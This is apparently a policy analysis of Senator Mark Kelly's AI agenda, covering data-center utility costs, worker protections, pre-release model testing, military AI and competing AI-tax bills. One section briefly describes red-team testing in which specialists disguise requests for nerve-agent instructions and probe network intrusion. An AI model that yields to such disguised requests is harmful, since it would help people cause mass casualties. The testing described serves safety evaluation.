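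Kelly was somewhat more specific in a letter that he and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, sent to the Trump administration. They asked officials to build worker protections into federal AI policy, guidance and purchasing, and to include unions and frontline workers in making that policy. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers* quotes them as writing that workers should know how employers use AI, what data they collect and how they reach decisions. They also wrote that workers should "have recourse when automated systems affect job assignments, evaluations, or employment decisions".

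The principles they endorsed come from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, which published them in October 2025. The principles include stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, better training, and a role for workers in AI research and development. The federation also wants copyright protection for creative workers and transparency about when employers use AI.

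The letter has no legal force, but its request about purchasing is practical. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, so companies that sell scheduling or monitoring software have good reason to meet its conditions. Officials would not need a new law to require that such software show workers why it gave them a low rating and let a manager overrule it. Vendors might then sell the same version to private employers, because maintaining two is expensive, but those employers could still switch the features off.

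None of the programs that Roll Call lists in the September bill deals with surveillance or bargaining. Omitting those issues limits the bill to taxes and spending, which could improve its chances if Democrats tried to pass it through budget reconciliation. That procedure generally excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, so a rule about who may fire a warehouse worker would probably be excluded.

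## The roadmap's proposals on data centers and AI safety

Two chapters of Senator Mark Kelly's roadmap concern people who may never lose a job to AI. One covers households that share a power grid with data centers, and the other covers anyone an unsafe AI model could harm. Roll Call's description of the September bill includes no program based on either chapter. Since the roadmap came out, states and companies have taken up much of the data center chapter, and Kelly has pursued parts of the safety chapter through other bills.

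### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Most American households buy electricity from a monopoly. Regulators let the utility charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return on what it invests. When it builds a power plant, it recovers the cost over decades from all its customers, including households, shops and factories. This works well when customers are small, because no single family needs its own power plant, and if one moves out, another moves in. It works less well for a data center, which can need a whole plant and then close.

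In Brookings' transcript, Kelly describes a company that came to an Arizona community asking for 250 megawatts, about as much power as 200,000 homes use on average. Suppose the utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a total cost of $2 billion, or 10 cents each. A household that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,200. The data center needs another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. To supply them, the utility spends $2 billion on a plant and power lines, which it will recover at $200 million a year for 20 years, plus $80 million a year on fuel and upkeep.

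If the utility averages the new costs with the old ones, everyone pays 10.4 cents. The data center pays $207 million a year for power that costs $280 million to supply, and the other customers make up the difference. If the data center has to cover its own costs, it pays 14 cents and nobody else's price changes.

If the data center closes after five years, the utility can stop buying fuel, but it still has to recover $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion. The plant becomes a stranded asset, meaning that it no longer serves its purpose but somebody still has to pay for it.

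| Situation | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,200 |
| Data center open, costs averaged | $1,244 |
| Data center open and paying its own costs | $1,200 |
| Data center closed, costs averaged | $1,320 |
| Data center closed, owner still paying under a 20-year contract | $1,200 |

A household loses more when a data center closes than when it opens, so charging data centers a higher price isn't enough unless they also have to keep paying if they leave. Kelly recognized this risk in the roadmap, writing that communities should not have to "gamble on AI's success" or pay the stranded costs.

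The example is harsher than many real cases. The plant could serve another customer, and would probably find one quickly in Phoenix, where companies have asked for as much new power as the two utilities already have. A new data center can lower bills if the utility has power to spare, because it helps pay for existing plants and lines.

It would be much worse if many data centers closed at once. In a speech reported in CyberScoop's *Sen. Mark Kelly*, Kelly warned that if AI is a bubble and it bursts badly, it "might make the downturn in 2008 look like a party". In such a crash, utilities would have few other buyers for their power, and a long contract with a bankrupt company would be worth little unless the utility had demanded a deposit.

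Kelly's original remedy was to have the AI Horizon Fund pay for some of the construction. If the fund paid the whole $2 billion in the example, the household's bill would fall to $1,135 while the data center was open and return to $1,200 if it closed, with the fund bearing the loss. But the data center would pay about 9.5 cents for power that costs 14 cents to supply, and the companies paying into the fund would cover the difference. Its developer would therefore have less reason to build where power was plentiful. Making each data center pay its own costs avoids that problem.

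### The roadmap's figures on power and water

Kelly wrote that data centers "currently" use about 4 percent of the nation's electricity, but the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report he cited gives that share for 2023. Data centers have grown quickly since then, so the share in 2026 is almost certainly higher.

His figure of 12 percent by 2030 is the top of a range, as he made clear by writing "up to". The Berkeley researchers projected between 6.7 and 12 percent for 2028. Kelly then wrote that the country *will* need more than 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity, but that is true only near the top of the range. American electricity use averages a little under 500 gigawatts, so going from 4 to 12 percent would add roughly 40 gigawatts of steady demand. Meeting that demand would take about 50 gigawatts of capacity, allowing for plants that are idle or under repair. If the share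 only doubled to 8 percent, the country would need about half as much.

The Phoenix-area requests that Kelly described in March 2026 add up to about 16 gigawatts, nearly a third of the roadmap's national figure. The national figure could therefore be too low, even though some of the Phoenix demand comes from chip factories and other businesses. But the requests could also be inflated, because developers often ask several utilities about the same project and build it only once.

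Kelly was probably too optimistic about electricity supply. He told the Brookings audience that the country had about 1.26 terawatts of generating capacity and that companies were waiting to connect another 2.6 terawatts, 95 percent of it solar and wind. Most projects in that queue never open. Berkeley researchers found that only about 14 percent of the capacity that entered the queue between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023. A solar farm also produces, on average, only about a quarter of its maximum output. Kelly was more cautious in the roadmap, where he wrote that solar power and batteries alone could not reliably power the AI industry and called for geothermal and nuclear energy as well.

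The water figure is also a maximum. Kelly wrote that a data center can use 5 million gallons a day, about as much as 10,000 to 50,000 people. The *Washington Post* article he cited gave a range of 1 to 5 million gallons, which is enough for 10,000 to 50,000 people at 100 gallons each, but he included only the top of the water range. In March he said one Arizona project called for as much water as 50,000 homes, which would be more than 10 million gallons a day, so he may have confused homes with people.

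A data center's water use depends largely on how it cools its computers. Evaporative cooling is cheap and saves electricity, but it uses up the water. A sealed system reuses the same liquid and needs very little new water, though it generally uses more power. Arizona has a water shortage and a strained grid, so either method adds to one of those problems.

### Tucson, company pledges and special rates

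In August 2025, six weeks before Kelly released the roadmap, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data center complex that needed to join the city to get its water. Kelly was probably referring to this vote when he told the Brookings audience about a council that rejected a data center. He blamed the companies for arriving late with poor answers. He also mentioned neighbors who objected to noise of 70 or 80 decibels a quarter of a mile away, and said that other Arizona towns had welcomed data centers that approached them early.

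Project Blue continued after the vote. The developer switched to a cooling system that needs far less water and kept the site outside the city limits. In December 2025, state regulators approved the developer's contract with the local electric utility. Tucson had forced the design change, but it couldn't decide where the power went or what it cost.

In January 2026, Microsoft said it would pay its share of electricity costs and minimize water use at its data centers. Kelly responded, "I think these companies are realizing they're going to have to chip in," according to Axios' *Sen. Mark Kelly*. The largest technology companies later signed President Trump's Rate Payer Protection Pledge, agreeing to supply the power for their own data centers. Broadband Breakfast reported that Kelly called it a "handshake deal" that would not protect customers.

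He has a point, because a customer whose bill goes up can't enforce a pledge. A data center's own costs are also hard to define. A company that builds a gas plant next to its data center may still rely on the grid when the plant breaks down, and a new transmission line may serve both a data center and three towns.

Special rates for large users are stronger because they bind the customer. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved a rule for the utility AEP Ohio that requires new data centers above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Virginia approved similar terms for Dominion Energy's largest customers, starting in 2027. After the Ohio rule took effect, data center requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the earlier requests were speculative.

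If the data center in the worked example had signed a 12-year contract covering 85 percent of the construction cost, its owner would have to keep paying $170 million a year even after the data center closed. The household would then pay $18 more a year instead of $120. But when the contract ended, eight years of construction payments would remain, and the household's increase would rise to $120 a year. A longer contract would protect households better, but fewer companies would sign it.

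Even a data center that pays for its own power lines can raise electricity prices for everyone else. In much of the eastern United States, utilities buy electricity on wholesale markets, where new demand raises the price for all buyers. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest of these markets, attributed to data centers $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough power plants for the year beginning June 2025. A special rate or a pledge to pay for new lines would not return that money to households.

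These changes make a federal fund for power less necessary than Kelly suggested at Brookings. States can make the company that causes a cost pay it, and they are better placed than Congress to do so because they regulate most household electricity prices. The fund could still help with lines that serve a whole region or with a small town's water system. It could also cover stranded costs if contracts failed in a bust, but its income would be falling at the same time. Kelly's decision to leave power and water out of the bill was reasonable.

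Two of the roadmap's cheaper ideas, neither of which needs $30 billion, deserve more attention. Kelly wanted data centers to use their batteries and backup generators to support the grid in heat waves and other emergencies. If a data center could cut its demand during the few dozen hours a year when the grid is most strained, the utility might need to build less for it. He also wanted common standards for reporting energy use, water use and emissions. A city council could then compare a developer's promises with what the developer's other sites use.

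### Testing AI models before release

Kelly's main safety proposal is to have experts test new AI models for misuse before developers release them. He suggests Congress could require red-teaming by trusted bodies, including government agencies with support from the fund. He names national laboratories and public safety agencies as candidates because they are used to sensitive work.

In a typical test, the developer gives outside specialists access to a model before release. A chemist might try to get instructions for making a nerve agent, disguising the request in different ways, while a security expert checks whether the model can break into a practice network. The specialists then judge how much more a person could do with the model than without it. The developer can respond by training the model to refuse, adding filters or delaying the release. Government testers are especially useful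 for nuclear weapons, because a tester needs classified knowledge to tell whether a dangerous answer is correct.

The Commerce Department already has a center for this kind of testing. Its first agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, are voluntary, so Kelly's proposal to require tests would go further. He does not say which models he would cover, how long the testers would have or, most importantly, what would happen if a model failed. A company in a hurry could ignore the agency if it could only give advice. Giving the agency power to block releases might hold up useful products for months, and would subject it to heavy political pressure over each decision.

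A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, answers more of these questions. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control or use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). Developers that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also covers outside testers. Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "independent verification organization" among the terms the draft would define in law.

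Kelly has probably come closest to legislating on this in the intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027, which he helped write as a member of the Intelligence Committee. Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* says the bill would "establish opportunities" for testing models before release, to help American firms keep foreign hackers and weapons programs from misusing them. This wording does not require testing, so it is weaker than what he suggested in the roadmap.

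Testing before release also misses some kinds of harm. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that he wanted Kelly to say more about discrimination in banking, education, employment and housing. A model that screens job applicants may reject older people more often without any single decision looking wrong. The pattern may only be visible across thousands of applications, so someone has to check the results after employers start using the model. Kelly calls for monitoring after release but doesn't say who would do it.

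### The questions Kelly left open

Kelly ended the safety chapter with six questions for experts, companies and the public:

- How should the military use AI on the battlefield?
- How can the country protect children from unsuitable or dangerous technology?
- How can it prevent criminals from using AI?
- How can it keep people from misusing AI in elections or to damage democracy?
- Who is accountable when AI causes real harm?
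- How should governments prepare for and respond to serious AI incidents?

Kelly has done some work on crime and on protecting vulnerable people. He and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, asked the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, how they test AI companions for safety. In the letter, excerpted by Capitol Releases, the senators also ask how the companies track hospitalizations, financial losses and deaths involving their products. These are good questions, because a chatbot that answers one message sensibly may still harm a lonely person over months of conversation, and a short test before release would probably miss that harm.

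Kelly has also introduced the Senior Chatbot Protection Act. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America calls the bill "absolutely a positive step forward" in making technology companies do their part, as quoted in Kelly's *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced*.

Kelly's floor speech on 22 September 2026 was much more alarmed than the roadmap. A year earlier he had treated safety mainly as a condition for getting people to use AI, noting that only 41 percent of Americans were willing to trust it. In the speech, he compared AI to a space shuttle launch, where "there's always a catastrophic failure lurking around every corner," according to Blog for Arizona. He said people inside the industry were discussing the chance that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade" while nobody was in charge. O'Sullivan quotes him telling colleagues that "no one else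 is coming to the rescue." He also criticized Trump for calling Americans' fears a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson for saying that Congress wasn't qualified to write the rules.

The speech bears most directly on the last of the six questions, how governments should respond to emerging threats. Kelly said leaders should study the data and act early. But the bill he announced in the same speech would pay for training, service jobs and unemployment benefits, which may be worth having but would not help prevent an AI system from causing a catastrophe. If Kelly believes the warnings he quoted, mandatory testing that could delay a release would be a more fitting response. He had already raised the idea of mandatory testing in the roadmap.

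### Kelly on military AI

Kelly, a former combat pilot who sits on the Armed Services Committee, has discussed AI safety in most detail when talking about war. In early 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company, and Anthropic sued. At Brookings, Kelly sided with the company, saying that it was reasonable for a contractor to object to some uses and that the United States should not have machines deciding on their own to kill people.

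But when asked about keeping a human in the loop for autonomous offensive systems, Kelly said the military would sometimes have to make exceptions "because of speed," according to MeriTalk. He didn't say which offensive systems he meant. The usual example is a defensive one, in which a ship under attack by several missiles may have only seconds to shoot them down, too little time for a sailor to approve each shot. An exception for offensive weapons is a bigger step, since the attacker can usually choose when to strike.

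Senator Mark Kelly also asked Pentagon officials whether the military was using AI to choose targets in the war with Iran and how much people were involved before a strike, according to his *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes*.

In June the Armed Services Committee added Senator Mark Kelly's language on "ultimate human responsibility" to its version of the annual defense bill. According to Kelly's summary (2026), the amendment would write into law the main parts of Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. On 5 June Trump had told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI and to update the directive within 90 days. If the amendment became law, the Pentagon could no longer change those parts of the directive on its own. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports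 that the amendment would effectively override Trump's order.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is less strict than "human in the loop" suggests, because a person doesn't have to approve every strike. The directive allows weapons that, once activated, choose and attack targets on their own, though senior officials usually review such weapons first. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of these weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang traces most of the committee's framework to Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, so Kelly was not its only author.

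Requiring a person to approve strikes may also offer little protection. Small Wars Journal describes an attack early in the Iran war that hit a school and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, relied on old information from when the school was part of a military compound. With Maven, a person reportedly needs only four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. If Baker is right, requiring a person to approve the strike would not have saved the school, because the mistake was in the database. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, called the amendment a step forward but warned that without ways to hold people accountable, it could preserve only the appearance of human control.

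Some of Kelly's amendments to the intelligence bill come closer to addressing this problem. One would have the Director of National Intelligence review how AI is used in targeting and whether the safety rules are adequate. Another would require a visible label on anything an AI system produces, so that an officer knows to check it. The label might prompt someone to ask how recent the information was, though it would not correct an old database. Kelly also wants studies of AI systems attacking each other and of how AI could accidentally escalate a conflict.

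The committee approved the defense bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it even though it included his amendment, objecting to its $1.15 trillion cost and to Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. The amendment will become law only if it survives in the final defense bill.

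## Supporters, critics and rival plans in Congress

Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act without a cosponsor, but it had many supporters outside Congress. Unions, former economic officials, Arizona leaders and a former president of Microsoft endorsed it and gave quite different reasons for making technology companies pay.

### Why supporters want the companies to pay

Jon Shirley, the former Microsoft president, makes the simplest argument in Senator Mark Kelly's collection of endorsements, that the companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause". Shirley gave up the presidency in 1990, so his view is weak evidence of what the industry thinks now. Under the same principle, a factory has to pay to clean up a river it polluted. Kelly's three taxes follow this principle only loosely, because they don't depend on how many jobs a company's AI displaces.

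In the roadmap, Senator Mark Kelly's office gave a different reason for making AI companies pay, saying they should "preserve and strengthen the foundation" of America's lead in AI. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu picked up this point when the roadmap came out. In a post that Kelly's office reproduced in *In the News*, he listed the foundations as workers' skills, energy and infrastructure, and called the paper a good starting point. This argument gives the companies a selfish reason to contribute, since the roadmap would have spent some of their money on the power grid they use. It fits the bill less well because unemployment benefits for laid-off workers don't improve a data center's power supply.

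Other supporters are mainly worried about timing. Jason Goldman recalled that when he built internet platforms early in his career, policy came years after the consequences. Kris Mayes, Arizona's attorney general, wants the state to prepare because nobody can yet predict what AI will do to the economy. Erika McEntarfer, whom President Trump fired as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025 after a weak jobs report, liked that the bill would help people just starting out as well as those displaced in mid-career. These are good reasons to have a fund ready, but they apply equally to a fund financed by ordinary taxpayers.

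The unions want influence as well as money. Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, praised Kelly for putting working people "at the table" when employers introduce AI. His support could help win over Republicans, since he spoke at their 2024 convention. A Teamsters local in Arizona welcomed the money for apprenticeships. Stephen Roe Lewis, the governor of the Gila River Indian Community, supported the training but also asked Congress to include tribal governments when it writes AI laws. Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, praised the provisions on AI literacy and college courses. Unions and universities could end up running programs that the fund pays for, so their support is weak evidence that the programs would work.

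Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, endorsed the bill as a way to help the country win the global competition over AI without leaving workers behind. She now runs RAISE US, which helps workers adjust to AI. It has raised $500 million, and its first partners include Bank of America and Anthropic, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. Raimondo opposes both slowing AI down and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Her support shows the bill can appeal to people on good terms with the industry.

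The roadmap had attracted even broader praise a year earlier. Nearly two dozen public figures backed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents ‘AI for America’ roadmap*, and Barack Obama wrote that the country needed more ideas like Kelly's. On the event page for *American Leadership in AI, Science, and Innovation*, the Center for American Progress called it common sense that AI companies should "pitch in". Some of the praise was vague. Third Way, a center-left think tank, was glad to see Kelly "thinking seriously" about jobs and energy, but that statement did not commit it to any proposal. The taxes were also only options for discussion then, which made the roadmap easier to praise.

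### What the companies and Republicans have said

No large AI company, national business group or White House official appears to have commented publicly on Kelly's bill. Their silence is weak evidence of their views, because a company has little reason to draw attention to a bill that isn't advancing by publicly attacking it.

Three weeks before Kelly introduced his bill, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also not answered questions about whether they supported AI taxes or public ownership.

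Yet some industry leaders have accepted the general idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, though he said it was against his own economic interest. In June 2026 he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, many people would probably need long-term income support. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Amodei proposed funding this support with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its use of AI tokens.

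Amodei proposed income support only if job losses were large and lasting, whereas Kelly would start charging companies now. A company could also favor a public fund but lobby against the tax meant to finance it.

Republicans have worked with Democrats on AI and jobs, but not on taxing AI companies. The sponsors of Republican Jim Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act include another Republican, Jon Husted, and two Democrats. In the House, the New York Republican Mike Lawler and the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed a tax credit for employers that train their workers in AI. The credit would equal 30 percent of the training cost, capped at $2,500 per worker each year. Unlike Kelly's taxes, this plan would move money from the government to companies.

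President Trump has shown more interest in the government owning part of the AI industry than in taxing it. In June 2026 he told reporters that he would meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes, and that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". His administration had taken a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025. The White House may therefore be open to sharing AI wealth with the public, but in a way closer to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal than to Kelly's.

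### Regulation or redistribution

*Democrats pivot on AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, describes the roadmap as a change of strategy for Democrats and contrasts it with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which emphasized safety. The article suggests that defeats over direct regulation may have caused the change. In August 2025, Colorado's legislators voted to delay the state's AI law, and a federal judge blocked a California law against election deepfakes. Taxing AI companies and spending the money would avoid such fights.

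The foundation objects that AI companies already pay taxes like any other business, so an extra tax would single out the earnings from one technology and redistribute them. If the tax grew too large and paid for programs of dubious value, the companies would have less to reinvest. But the foundation concedes that heavy-handed regulation of AI models could stifle start-ups, and it does not say which risk is greater.

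A good reply is that regulation and redistribution address different harms. Suppose an AI model passes every safety test, breaks no law and does a paralegal's work well. The better it works, the more likely she is to lose her job, and no safety rule would help her. Congress could stop her employer from using the model, which the foundation would surely like even less. If it doesn't, it can leave her to bear the whole loss or give her some of the money others gain.

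That reply justifies helping the paralegal, but it doesn't settle who should pay. Congress has previously taxed an industry for harm it caused, as with coal and black lung disease, and the foundation cites the charge on telephone companies as a precedent. But those charges fell on the industry that caused the harm or provided the service. An advertising tax to help a displaced paralegal is harder to justify on those grounds, so the objection to singling out a few companies still has some merit.

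The foundation's argument about electricity is more convincing. It argues that the problem should be left to state and local regulators, because federal money would keep bad rates in place and move more of the risk to taxpayers. Kelly has since dropped power and water from his bill, so the objection no longer applies to the bill.

Democrats never gave up on regulation either. Kelly raised mandatory testing in the roadmap, and the foundation wondered how much of a pivot the roadmap was, given his wish to involve unions in designing AI. It also warned that Democrats' priorities could change once they regained power, and there are early signs of this. After winning reelection in November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado called for regulating the most advanced models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches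 Democrats' AI line*).

### Criticism from the left

Critics on the left think a plan like Kelly's would take too little from the companies and leave them in control. Fast Company's *'AI for America' wants to be a New Deal for workers* argued in its headline that the roadmap "needs teeth". Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use, an approach similar to the charge Kelly considered and dropped.

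Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants an AI tax to slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs. In an op-ed for The American Prospect, he argued that the tax should target companies that stand to make billions by laying people off. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI. Kelly's bill would do little to satisfy either of them, since a company could pay all three taxes and keep replacing its staff. Casar and Sanders both introduced their own bills before Kelly introduced his.

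### Sanders's tax paid in stock

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Finance Committee that day. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns, often built from oil money. Alaska has one, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the bill text from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, would require a company with more than $200 million a year in AI-related receipts to issue new stock to the Treasury until the government owned half of the company. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. It would lose no cash, but its existing owners' combined stake would fall from 100% to 50%.

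The text covers data centers, AI chips, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, which is much broader than the tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that Osmonbekov describes. A company such as Amazon would first have to separate its AI business from the rest, and the government would take half of the AI part.

The public would also get a say in how the companies behave. The president would choose seven commissioners from lists supplied by leaders of Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the government's shares and put directors on each company's board. Those directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit, even against the interests of other shareholders.

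Sanders estimated that the fund would initially pay about $1,000 a person each year. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives the amount as monthly, which can't be right. Paying 340 million people $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion annually. The bill would let Congress spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year, so the fund would have to hold $6.8 trillion of stock, and the companies would have to be worth twice that, or $13.6 trillion. That total is conceivable if chip makers count, because Nvidia alone passed $4 trillion in 2025. A monthly payment would require companies worth more than $160 trillion, far more than the whole US stock market.

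Even the yearly payment is optimistic. The fund could never be forced to sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends. To give the government $340 billion, the companies would have to pay out $680 billion in total. The earlier estimate, based on tax rates, was that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together made roughly $410 billion in the United States in 2025.

The aims also conflict. If the government's directors stopped a company from replacing its staff, the company might earn less, which would shrink everyone's payment. Congress would also have to approve the payments by law, whereas Kelly wanted his fund to avoid yearly votes.

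### H.R. 10044 and its rising tax

Casar and two other House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, introduced H.R. 10044 in August 2026. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, companies that develop or sell access to large AI models would pay the higher of 2 percent of the value of the tokens they process and 3 percent of their revenue from AI services. The 3 percent rate is the same as Amodei's.

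Both rates would go up when unemployment rose above 5 percent, as measured by U-4, a broad measure that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the official unemployment rate, which was 4.1 percent in October, so the lowest rates would apply today.

All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would share its initials with the Works Progress Administration that Franklin Roosevelt created in 1935. The new agency would give grants to states, towns, tribes, schools and charities to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could go to training.

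Because the tax would go up in a recession, the fund would get more money when people needed jobs, while Kelly's advertising and profits taxes would probably bring in less. But the higher rates would apply whatever caused the recession, even to AI companies that were themselves in trouble. They also wouldn't discourage layoffs much, because no single employer's decisions would noticeably change the national rate.

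At the lowest rates, the program would be small. If American customers spend $200 billion a year on AI services, the higher guess in the earlier revenue estimate, a 3 percent tax would raise $6 billion. That would pay for 80,000 jobs at $75,000 each, including benefits, if none of it went to training. Roosevelt's program employed more than 3 million people at its peak, when the country had well under half its current population.

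### One company under all three plans

| | Kelly's bill | H.R. 10044 | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The largest technology companies | Developers and sellers of large AI models | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI-related receipts |
| In what form | Cash, through three taxes | Cash, at a rate that rises with unemployment | New stock, until the government owns half |
| Who receives | Unemployed workers, trainees, people in service jobs, small businesses | People hired into public-interest jobs, and some trainees | Everyone, through payments and public services |
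| Public control of the companies | None | None | Half the shares and seats on the board |

An imaginary developer sells $20 billion of AI services a year to American customers, shows no ads and loses money. Investors value it at $400 billion. It processes tokens worth $25 billion, including the answers it gives away free. A few years later it sells $60 billion of services, processes tokens worth $70 billion and earns a $25 billion profit on $100 billion of capital.

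The rates in Kelly's bill are assumed, as in the earlier examples, to be 2 percent of the price of AI services and 30 percent of profits above a 10 percent return on capital. For H.R. 10044, the table also shows what would happen if higher unemployment doubled both rates, which is another assumption.

| | Early year, no profit | Later year, $25 billion profit |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's bill | $0.4 billion | $5.7 billion |
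| H.R. 10044, low unemployment | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| H.R. 10044, rates doubled | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Sanders's bill | Stock worth $200 billion, no cash | $5 billion, if the company pays $10 billion in dividends |

H.R. 10044 would raise more than Kelly's bill while the company was losing money, but less once it was making large profits. Sanders's plan would take far more from the owners than either bill, but the government might wait years for any cash, so it is the least useful plan for someone who loses a job soon. It would be the most valuable to the public if AI companies eventually earned enormous profits and paid them out.

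Sanders's tax would also make it expensive for the developer to raise money. Whenever it issued new stock, it would have to give the government an equal number of shares. After the initial tax, the private owners and the government would each hold $200 billion of stock. If new investors then put in $80 billion, the company would be worth $480 billion, of which the government would own $240 billion and the new investors $80 billion. The original owners' stake would fall by $40 billion, to $160 billion, so they might decide against the investment.

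Kelly argued in a floor speech that AI companies got rich from humanity's work. Sanders makes the same argument in his bill, and his remedy arguably follows from it more naturally than Kelly's, since someone who helped create a business might expect to own part of it. Kelly's approach is better for paying benefits to particular people in the next few years, and it would leave the companies free to raise money.

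### Kelly's latest case and the 2028 election

When Kelly launched the roadmap, he pitched it as a way to avoid falling behind China, Axios reported. By January 2026 he was telling Axios that ordinary Americans were too worried about affordability to care much about AI's promise. In a TIME article on 4 December 2026, *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, he kept the idea of a race but changed what it would mean to win, writing that "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans" (Kelly, 2026).

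Two days earlier, Kelly had discussed the bill at Georgetown University. He said that if you lose your job and can't feed your kids, "almost nothing else matters", according to his office's release, carried by Targeted News Service. The invitation from the Economic Dignity Lab and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth also listed a tax adviser from the Senate Finance Committee and the economists Harry Holzer and Ioana Marinescu, whose studies of pandemic benefits are relevant to Kelly's proposal.

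If Kelly runs for president in 2028, the plan would suit his campaign. Axios placed him among Democrats who don't want to be the anti-AI party but think Republicans have let AI companies grow with too little oversight. A tax on large technology companies could appeal to union members in a Democratic primary without committing him to the public ownership Sanders proposes. He could campaign on it even if Congress didn't pass it.

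This gives him a reason to keep working on the plan, but it also makes Republican help less likely, since few Republicans will want to give a possible opponent a victory. Kelly has also attacked Trump over AI, though his bill would need Trump's signature. In May 2026, after Trump abandoned an executive order on testing AI models, Kelly wrote that policy shouldn't depend on "whichever billionaire gets the President on the phone last", according to Kelly's office in *READ*.

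### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Kelly's bill, Sanders's bill and H.R. 10044 will almost certainly lapse when the current Congress ends. If their sponsors reintroduce them, committees led by Democrats could give them the hearings and votes they have not yet had.

Ron Wyden, who is in line to lead the Senate Finance Committee, may prefer to build on his own proposals and borrow from Kelly's. The two senators want the same replacement rate, but they would have to agree on which companies to tax and who should pay for the higher benefits.

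Democrats could try to pass the taxes and benefits through budget reconciliation, but Trump could still veto the bill. To override him, many Republicans would have to vote for a new tax on some of the country's largest companies. Kelly's taxes therefore have little chance of becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or accepts them as part of a larger bargain.

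Some of the plan's supporters are pessimistic too. On 18 November, two weeks after the elections, Raimondo told a Harvard audience she had "almost no confidence" the federal government would address AI's threat to jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

The parts of Kelly's agenda that don't involve taxes have a much better chance of passing. Republicans already support collecting more data on AI and jobs, and some support retraining. Congress could put those measures into a larger bill that Trump wanted to sign.

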